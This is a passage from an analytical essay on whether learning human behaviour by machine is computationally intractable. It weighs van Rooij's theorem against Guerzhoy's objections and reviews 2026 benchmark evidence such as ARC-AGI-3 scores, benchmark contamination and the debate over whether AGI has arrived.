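The committee puzzle is NP-complete in general, but it is easy in the particular case where every committee has two members. You can put one person in one camp, put everyone who shares a committee with that person in the other, and continue until everyone has a place or two people on the same committee end up in the same camp. Guerzhoy gives a similar example from logic. Human behaviour also has a lot of structure. People playing chess mostly make legal moves, and the scenes people see contain objects and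 edges, not random dots.

This objection seems to refute the claim that the theorem is about human behaviour. It also undermines the claim that, because Ingenia works under ideal conditions, the real task must be at least as hard as hers. Perfect data and a low standard of success make her problem easier than an engineer's, but having to cope with every distribution makes it harder, and nobody has shown that the first effect outweighs the second.

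The limit on the program's length causes a further problem, because a longer program might beat chance even when no program of length *k* does. If Ingenia's method could return longer programs, it might beat chance whether or not a perfect short program existed, and step 3 would give the wrong answer. Van Rooij and colleagues let her buy more memory, but her program must then fit within the new limit, whereas engineers who find a network too small can train a larger one.

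Removing the limit on length would take a major discovery. Theorists have proved that if all NP problems were easy in typical cases, a fast method could learn every rule that a reasonably small circuit computes, from any distribution that a computer can sample quickly. So proving that such learning is intractable if P ≠ NP, without a tight limit on length, would also settle a well-known open question, by showing that NP problems are hard in typical cases if they are hard in the worst case.

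Van Rooij has stressed that the theorem covers only distributions that a computer can sample in polynomial time. Guerzhoy answers that these still include countless distributions no human population would produce, such as the outputs of a cryptographic hash function, which scrambles its input irreversibly. *Combining Psychology With Artificial Intelligence*, a 2026 article in *Current Directions in Psychological Science*, repeats the claim that approximating human cognition by machine learning is intractable. That claim still needs a proof that human behaviour is one of the hard distributions.

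One could try to supply it by pointing out that people can carry out algorithms, including ciphers. Guerzhoy doubts this would work. People usually need pen and paper for long calculations, and if the training data included their written steps, the task might become easy, as it does for parity. If the data left out a secret key, no learner could predict the result, but that failure would hardly be interesting, because a machine only has to learn how to use a cipher, not crack other people's, to learn as well as they do.

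### What human learners show

Children learn within a few years to behave like the people around them, which seems to refute any claim that the task is intractable. Cognitive scientists generally assume that people can have only those abilities that a brain can exercise in a realistic time, which *Parameterized Complexity of Theory of Mind Reasoning in Dynamic Epistemic Logic* calls the tractable cognition thesis. Van Rooij and colleagues allow for this thesis because their theorem is about how hard it is to find a program, not how hard it is to run one once found.

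But a child also finds a program, in the sense that learning produces the adult's brain. If thought is computation, as van Rooij and colleagues grant, then an emulated newborn raised among people would in principle be a learning method too, and Ingenia may use any method she likes. The emulation would learn human behaviour well, although it would fail on a cipher. So on their own assumptions, a practical method for learning human behaviour exists, at least for situations no more complicated than people can handle.

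The reply doesn't fully settle the matter, because the newborn's inherited structure might be what makes the task tractable. A method that starts with that structure skips the problem of finding it, which might itself be intractable. *How Intractability Spans the Cognitive and Evolutionary Levels of Explanation*, which van Rooij co-wrote, raised this problem for theories that evolution produced an efficient mind, and it applies equally to claims that engineers could build an efficient learner.

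But evolution did find the structure. In his later paper, Guerzhoy argues that if P ≠ NP implies that no physical process can tractably produce human-level language, then either P = NP or something exponentially unlikely happened on Earth. He thinks it is more reasonable to doubt that P ≠ NP than to believe in such luck. However, his reply to van Rooij and colleagues suggests that evolution may have faced one of the easier cases even if P ≠ NP.

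Evolution's success is also compatible with the search needing more resources than any engineer could have. Intractability describes how resources grow with the size of a problem, and evolution solved a problem of one particular size. With Cotra's estimate of 10<sup>41</sup> FLOP, a process could try every setting of more than a hundred on-off switches. The existence of human learners therefore shows only that evolution's resources and luck were enough to find the inherited structure, which is much weaker than showing that engineers can find an equivalent.

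The same fact about growth also limits what the Ingenia theorem shows, because the theorem gives no size at which learning becomes impractical. *Complexity no Bar to AI*, an essay on similar arguments against very powerful AI, objects that these arguments ignore constant factors and the possibility of using more resources. An exponential method may be usable on a small problem, and a polynomial method may still be impractical, since one that takes *n*<sup>10</sup> steps needs 10<sup>30</sup> steps when *n* is 1,000.

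### What a proof would need

Anyone who wants to prove that human behaviour is unlearnable must first define it mathematically, or at least identify a property that makes it hard to learn. They could then try a reduction like Blum and Rivest's, but every example it produced would have to be something people might really do. Guerzhoy sees no reason in principle why such a reduction couldn't exist, though nobody has come close to finding one.

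The proof would also have to deal with inductive bias. For any single computable rule, some possible learner has that rule built in and needs no examples. A proof that human behaviour is hard to learn must therefore specify what knowledge the learner may start with, and count the work of obtaining any more. If the proof excluded everything a newborn inherits, it might show that a blank learner would fail, but engineers don't have to start with one. They can copy features of the brain, run large searches over network designs, or train on text that people have written.

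A proof that human behaviour is learnable would need an equally precise definition of that behaviour, and evidence that it has structure a known training method can exploit. The proof that parity can be learned when the intermediate steps are written out is a small example. A proof for human behaviour would also have to state how many examples and operations learning takes, not just give a polynomial bound. For human-level learning, the number of examples would have to be comparable to the number a child encounters.

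Unlike unlearnability, learnability could be established without a theorem, by a working machine. Guerzhoy expects that if anyone ever demonstrates a system with human-level language, the demonstration will come before a proof that such a system is possible.

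## What AI systems built so far add to the case

Current AI systems are the closest engineers have come to a human-level learner, but their most impressive results mostly concern performance rather than learning. In September 2026, OpenAI reported that its new model GPT-6 Astra had scored 98% on Tier 4 of FrontierMath, the hardest part of a set of problems mathematicians wrote to challenge specialists. Very few people could come close to that. But the score counts correct answers regardless of how much mathematics the model was trained on, so it is evidence of human-level intelligence in one subject but hardly any evidence of human-level learning.

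A model that performs well can still be poor at learning. According to OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026), Astra's predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, had solved the cycle double cover conjecture, a long-standing problem about networks of points and lines. Yet Sol's poor results on some simple puzzle games in ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark that measures learning, confused its developers.

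### Games without instructions

The ARC Prize Foundation, a non-profit, released the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark in March 2026. The foundation's paper, *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), defines AGI as the ability to acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can. This definition is close to human-level learning, and stricter than the many that leave out efficiency.

Each game appears on a grid of 64 by 64 coloured squares. The player can press a few keys or select a square, and sees what has changed after each move. A model is told only that it is playing a game and should win. It has to find out by experiment what each key does, how the objects behave and what counts as winning. Later levels combine rules from earlier ones. The designers left out words, numbers and familiar pictures, so players have to rely on basic ideas, for example that objects persist and collide.

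The score depends on how many moves a player needs in a game it has not seen before, including moves spent exploring. If the human baseline for a level is *h* moves and the model takes *a*, the model scores (*h*/*a*)² for that level, with a cap on the credit for using unusually few moves. A model that takes 20 moves where people take 10 therefore scores 25%. Later levels count for more, and the foundation stops an attempt once the model has used five times the human number of moves. The score does not count thinking between moves, so it measures how much experience a player needs but not how much computation.

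Every game is solvable by some people, but not necessarily by everyone. The foundation tested each game on ten members of the public and kept it only if at least two finished every level on their first attempt. The baseline for a level is roughly the median among those who completed it. A randomly chosen person would therefore probably score below 100%, and a model that scores 100% matches the people who succeeded rather than everyone who tried.

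The foundation tests commercial models on 55 unpublished games, whose rules have little in common with those of the 25 public games. In March, the best model, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, scored 0.50%. The first level of a five-level game is worth one fifteenth of that game's score, so a model could score about 0.50% by matching people on the first level of four games and failing everywhere else.

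### Two scores for GPT-6 Astra

Six months later, ARC Prize tested Astra and published two scores, 62.7% and 99.9%, in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. The scores come from different harnesses, the software that controls what a model sees and what it can remember. With the Standard harness, which is the same for every company's models, a model keeps only the notes it selects to carry forward after each move. With the Provider Adapter, it also keeps its hidden reasoning from earlier moves, and the software condenses the record when it grows too long.

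| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

Reasoning effort is a setting that controls how much a model works through before it answers. Astra did far better with the adapter and no extra reasoning than with the Standard harness and maximum effort, so memory mattered more here than effort. TNW's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that many reports, including its own, had compared Astra's 99.9% with Sol's 7.8%, although Sol's score came from the Standard harness. OpenAI says that keeping the reasoning and condensing long records had already tripled Sol's scores. On the Standard harness, Sol scored 7.8% and Astra 62.7%, still a very large improvement.

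It is less obvious which of Astra's scores to compare with people's. Human players remember their own thoughts, so the adapter puts Astra in conditions closer to theirs, but ARC Prize believes that a future AGI should be able to solve the games with the Standard harness. With the adapter and maximum reasoning, Astra needed fewer moves than the human baseline on 96% of levels, and 51.7% fewer per level on average. On that measure, it learned the games from less experience than the people who solved them. The 99.9% run cost about $340 a game, compared with roughly $13 for a human player, but a system can learn as well as a person without being as cheap.

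When a harness is designed around particular games, its designers can build their own understanding of those games into it. *ARC-AGI-3* reports that Claude Opus 4.6 scored 0% on two public games without help. With a harness from researchers at Duke University, it scored 97.1% on one and still 0% on the other. The Provider Adapter, by contrast, manages memory and, according to ARC Prize, contains no advice about the games.

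Astra's notes suggest that it worked out the rules rather than just trying moves until something happened. It invented a compact notation for recording details such as where it was, whether it was carrying anything and which way it faced. In a separate test, it could also write and run programs. In a maze with guards, it wrote a program to find routes, then others to handle combat and predict patrols, and checked the predictions against what happened. The human players had no such tools, so that test shows what the model and its tools can do together.

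### Contaminated and badly built tests

Landgrebe and Smith think rising scores mainly show how good developers have become at optimising for tests. Their main example is SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark in which models try to fix real software faults and automatic tests check the fixes. OpenAI stopped reporting scores on it in February 2026, after its staff audited 138 problems that a strong model didn't solve consistently. They found serious flaws in 59.4% of these problems, including tests that rejected correct solutions. They also found that models from several companies could reproduce some of the reference solutions from memory.

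Memorised solutions inflate a model's score, while tests that reject correct answers lower it. The auditors chose the 138 problems because a model had trouble with them, so they were not a random sample. They made up just over a quarter of the benchmark, and the audit found flaws in about 16% of the whole set. Flaws on this scale make a score near 80% hard to interpret, but they don't show that the models can't program.

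Landgrebe and Smith cite more straightforward evidence of contamination. In one study, researchers hid one of the wrong answers in multiple-choice questions, and some commercial models could guess the hidden text. This is hard to explain unless the questions were in their training data. Landgrebe and Smith also cite a review that examined 55 studies and found no consistently reliable method of detecting contamination, so developers can rarely rule it out.

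Keeping the test questions secret doesn't completely solve the problem, because a developer can generate millions of similar tasks and train on those. The ARC Prize Foundation believes that this happened, by accident or design, with its two earlier benchmarks, which test whether a system can find the rule behind a few pairs of coloured grids. *ARC-AGI-3* reports that Google's Gemini 3 used the benchmark's numbering of the colours while reasoning, although the prompt hadn't mentioned it. The foundation therefore made the unpublished games in the new benchmark unlike the public ones.

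This allows a fairly direct test of Landgrebe and Smith's prediction that machines will fail on test data that is kept out of training and regularly renewed. The best score on the unpublished games instead rose from 0.50% to 62.7% in six months, even without the adapter.

A sceptic could still question the result. To test a commercial model, the foundation has to send the games to the company's computers, and it accepts that this carries a small risk of leaks. OpenAI could also have trained Astra on many games of the same general kind. A good check on both possibilities would be to test Astra on new games that were written after its training ended and use a different format.

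Landgrebe and Smith could also reply that the games have fixed rules, while their argument concerns open environments that keep changing. That reply would protect their claim that human-level AI is impossible, but they would have to give up the broader prediction that machines fail on anything missing from their training. They concede that bad benchmarks don't prove impossibility, and that models keep making measurable, if more modest, progress on tests that resist contamination.

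### Claims that human-level intelligence has arrived

In February 2026, Eddy Keming Chen, Mikhail Belkin, Leon Bergen and David Danks argued in *Nature* that large language models already have general intelligence. According to Johnson's article for the University of California, they argue that people don't have to be perfect, master every subject or make revolutionary discoveries to count as intelligent, so it would be unfair to require this of machines. Models can already hold a conversation, win gold medals at olympiads and solve doctoral-level problems in several subjects. In one Turing test, judges identified GPT-4.5 as human 73% of the time, much more often than they did the actual humans.

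Chen and his colleagues also respond to the objection that children need far less data than models do. In a passage quoted in Daily Nous' *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?*, they reply that a chess master who took ten years to reach a given level is as good as one who took one year. This is a fair defence of the claim that models have human-level intelligence, but in making it they also concede that models may not have human-level learning.

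In the same discussion, the philosopher Tim Maudlin used a table of stored replies, like Ned Block's, to argue that behaviour alone can't establish intelligence. When a person answers well, we also know that they have a human brain and aren't looking up the answers, but we know quite different things about a computer. This worry is reasonable for familiar exam questions, but less so for unfamiliar games, whose moves nobody could have stored in advance. Another philosopher, Daniel Story, pointed out that Chen and his colleagues define general intelligence by the tasks humans can do, but later dismiss physical tasks as irrelevant.

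In *Rumors of AGI's arrival have been greatly exaggerated*, Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Marcus reply that success on benchmarks is not general intelligence, which requires flexibility in new situations. They describe an experiment in which people and language models judged the reliability of news sources. The two groups often reached the same verdicts, but when the evidence was thin or conflicting, people tended to withhold judgment while the models stayed confident. They also cite medical models that gave correct answers even when key information was missing, which suggests that the models weren't reasoning from that information.

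These are good reasons not to rely on final answers alone. But Quattrociocchi and colleagues also say that models struggle with long chains of reasoning and with generalising reliably to new situations. Astra's results count against that as a general claim, because the games are new to the player and later levels require everything learned in earlier ones.

Some people in the industry went further when Astra came out. Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era* reports that Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, suggested people may one day date the creation of AGI to about this time, and perhaps to this model. Jensen Huang, head of the chip company Nvidia, said AGI had arrived. Both men profit from such claims. Entrepreneur's *AI Benchmark Scores Don't Tell the Whole Story* contrasts Huang's statement with the view of the business professor Ethan Mollick, who describes current systems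 as "jagged AGI", superhuman in some areas and unreliable in others.

ARC Prize, whose benchmark provided some of the best evidence, called the results a major milestone and said that Astra had surpassed human parity in action efficiency, but it declined to claim that Astra is AGI. The benchmark's games are small, their rules never involve chance, and each has a definite goal. Much of what people learn, such as how to run a business or bring up a child, has none of these features. By ARC Prize's definition, AGI must be able to acquire *any* skill a human can, and success at one kind of game can't establish that.

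### Learning after deployment

A person usually gets much better at a job over a year. Developers, however, normally fix a language model's weights before releasing it, so anything it learns afterwards has to fit into the current conversation or into notes it can read later. In this respect it resembles a brain emulation with frozen synapses. David Duffy, a contributor to the Daily Nous discussion, compares language models to people with neurological conditions who can't recall earlier conversations. He is right that such people can still be generally intelligent, but they are severely impaired as learners.

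Developers could keep adjusting the weights, but new training can destroy old skills, a problem known as catastrophic forgetting. In 1989, Michael McCloskey and Neal Cohen trained a small network to add 1 to other numbers. When they then trained it to add 2, it soon lost most of what it had learned before. Mixing old examples with new ones reduces the forgetting, but developers have to store the old examples and train on them again. Children forget things too, but they learn new words every day without rehearsing all the old ones.

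Written notes can partly replace changes to the weights. The software company Agno reports that a small Google model averaged 37 on ARC-AGI-3 games without help, and 96 with notes written by GPT-5.6. With the notes, it also produced only a third as much text per game. This is weak evidence, since Agno has an interest in the result and used public games, and a note about how to win a game may work like a walkthrough. But it does show that one model can use another's notes. People also use each other's notes, but they can't take in a year's worth in a few seconds.

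Notes probably work best for facts and procedures. They may work much worse for skills that are hard to put into words, such as hearing that an engine is about to fail. They also have to be short enough for the model to read, or somebody has to find the relevant ones. The Provider Adapter shows that condensed records can work for games that people finish in minutes, but this is little evidence about work in which a detail can turn out to matter months later.

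ARC-AGI-3 doesn't measure this kind of learning, because each game is a separate test and the model's notes last only as long as the game. The human players tried about nine games in a session and could carry useful habits from one to the next. A simple extension would give people and models a hundred games in a row and compare how much each group improves between the first ten and the last ten.

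### What would count as human-level learning

Astra runs on existing chips, is small enough for OpenAI to offer to customers, and came from a training process that engineers devised. If its scores are sound, all five claims are true of one narrow ability, learning small games with fixed rules as efficiently as the adults who solve them. Human-level learning covers most of the domains people master, and Astra is only partial evidence for the same claims about it, mainly that such learning is possible with available data and compute and that engineers can find it. Astra had been trained on far more text than any person has read before it played the games, but the adults had decades of experience too, so the scores compare a trained model with an experienced adult.

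A convincing test would cover many kinds of learning. Researchers could give a random sample of adults and the machine the same lessons and the same amount of practice in subjects such as an invented language, an unfamiliar trade, a new branch of mathematics and the accounts of a fictional company. The material would have to be new to both the people and the machine, and engineers could not adjust the machine once the test began. The researchers would test the people and the machine at the end of the course and again six months later, after both had learned other things.

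If the machine matched the median person, counting those who failed, in most subjects both at the end of the course and six months later, it would have human-level learning by any reasonable standard for an adult. If it matched them only at the end of the course, the main thing missing would be a way to retain what it learns. Someone who thinks training should count as the machine's childhood could also require it to reach this standard with no more experience than a person has had since birth.
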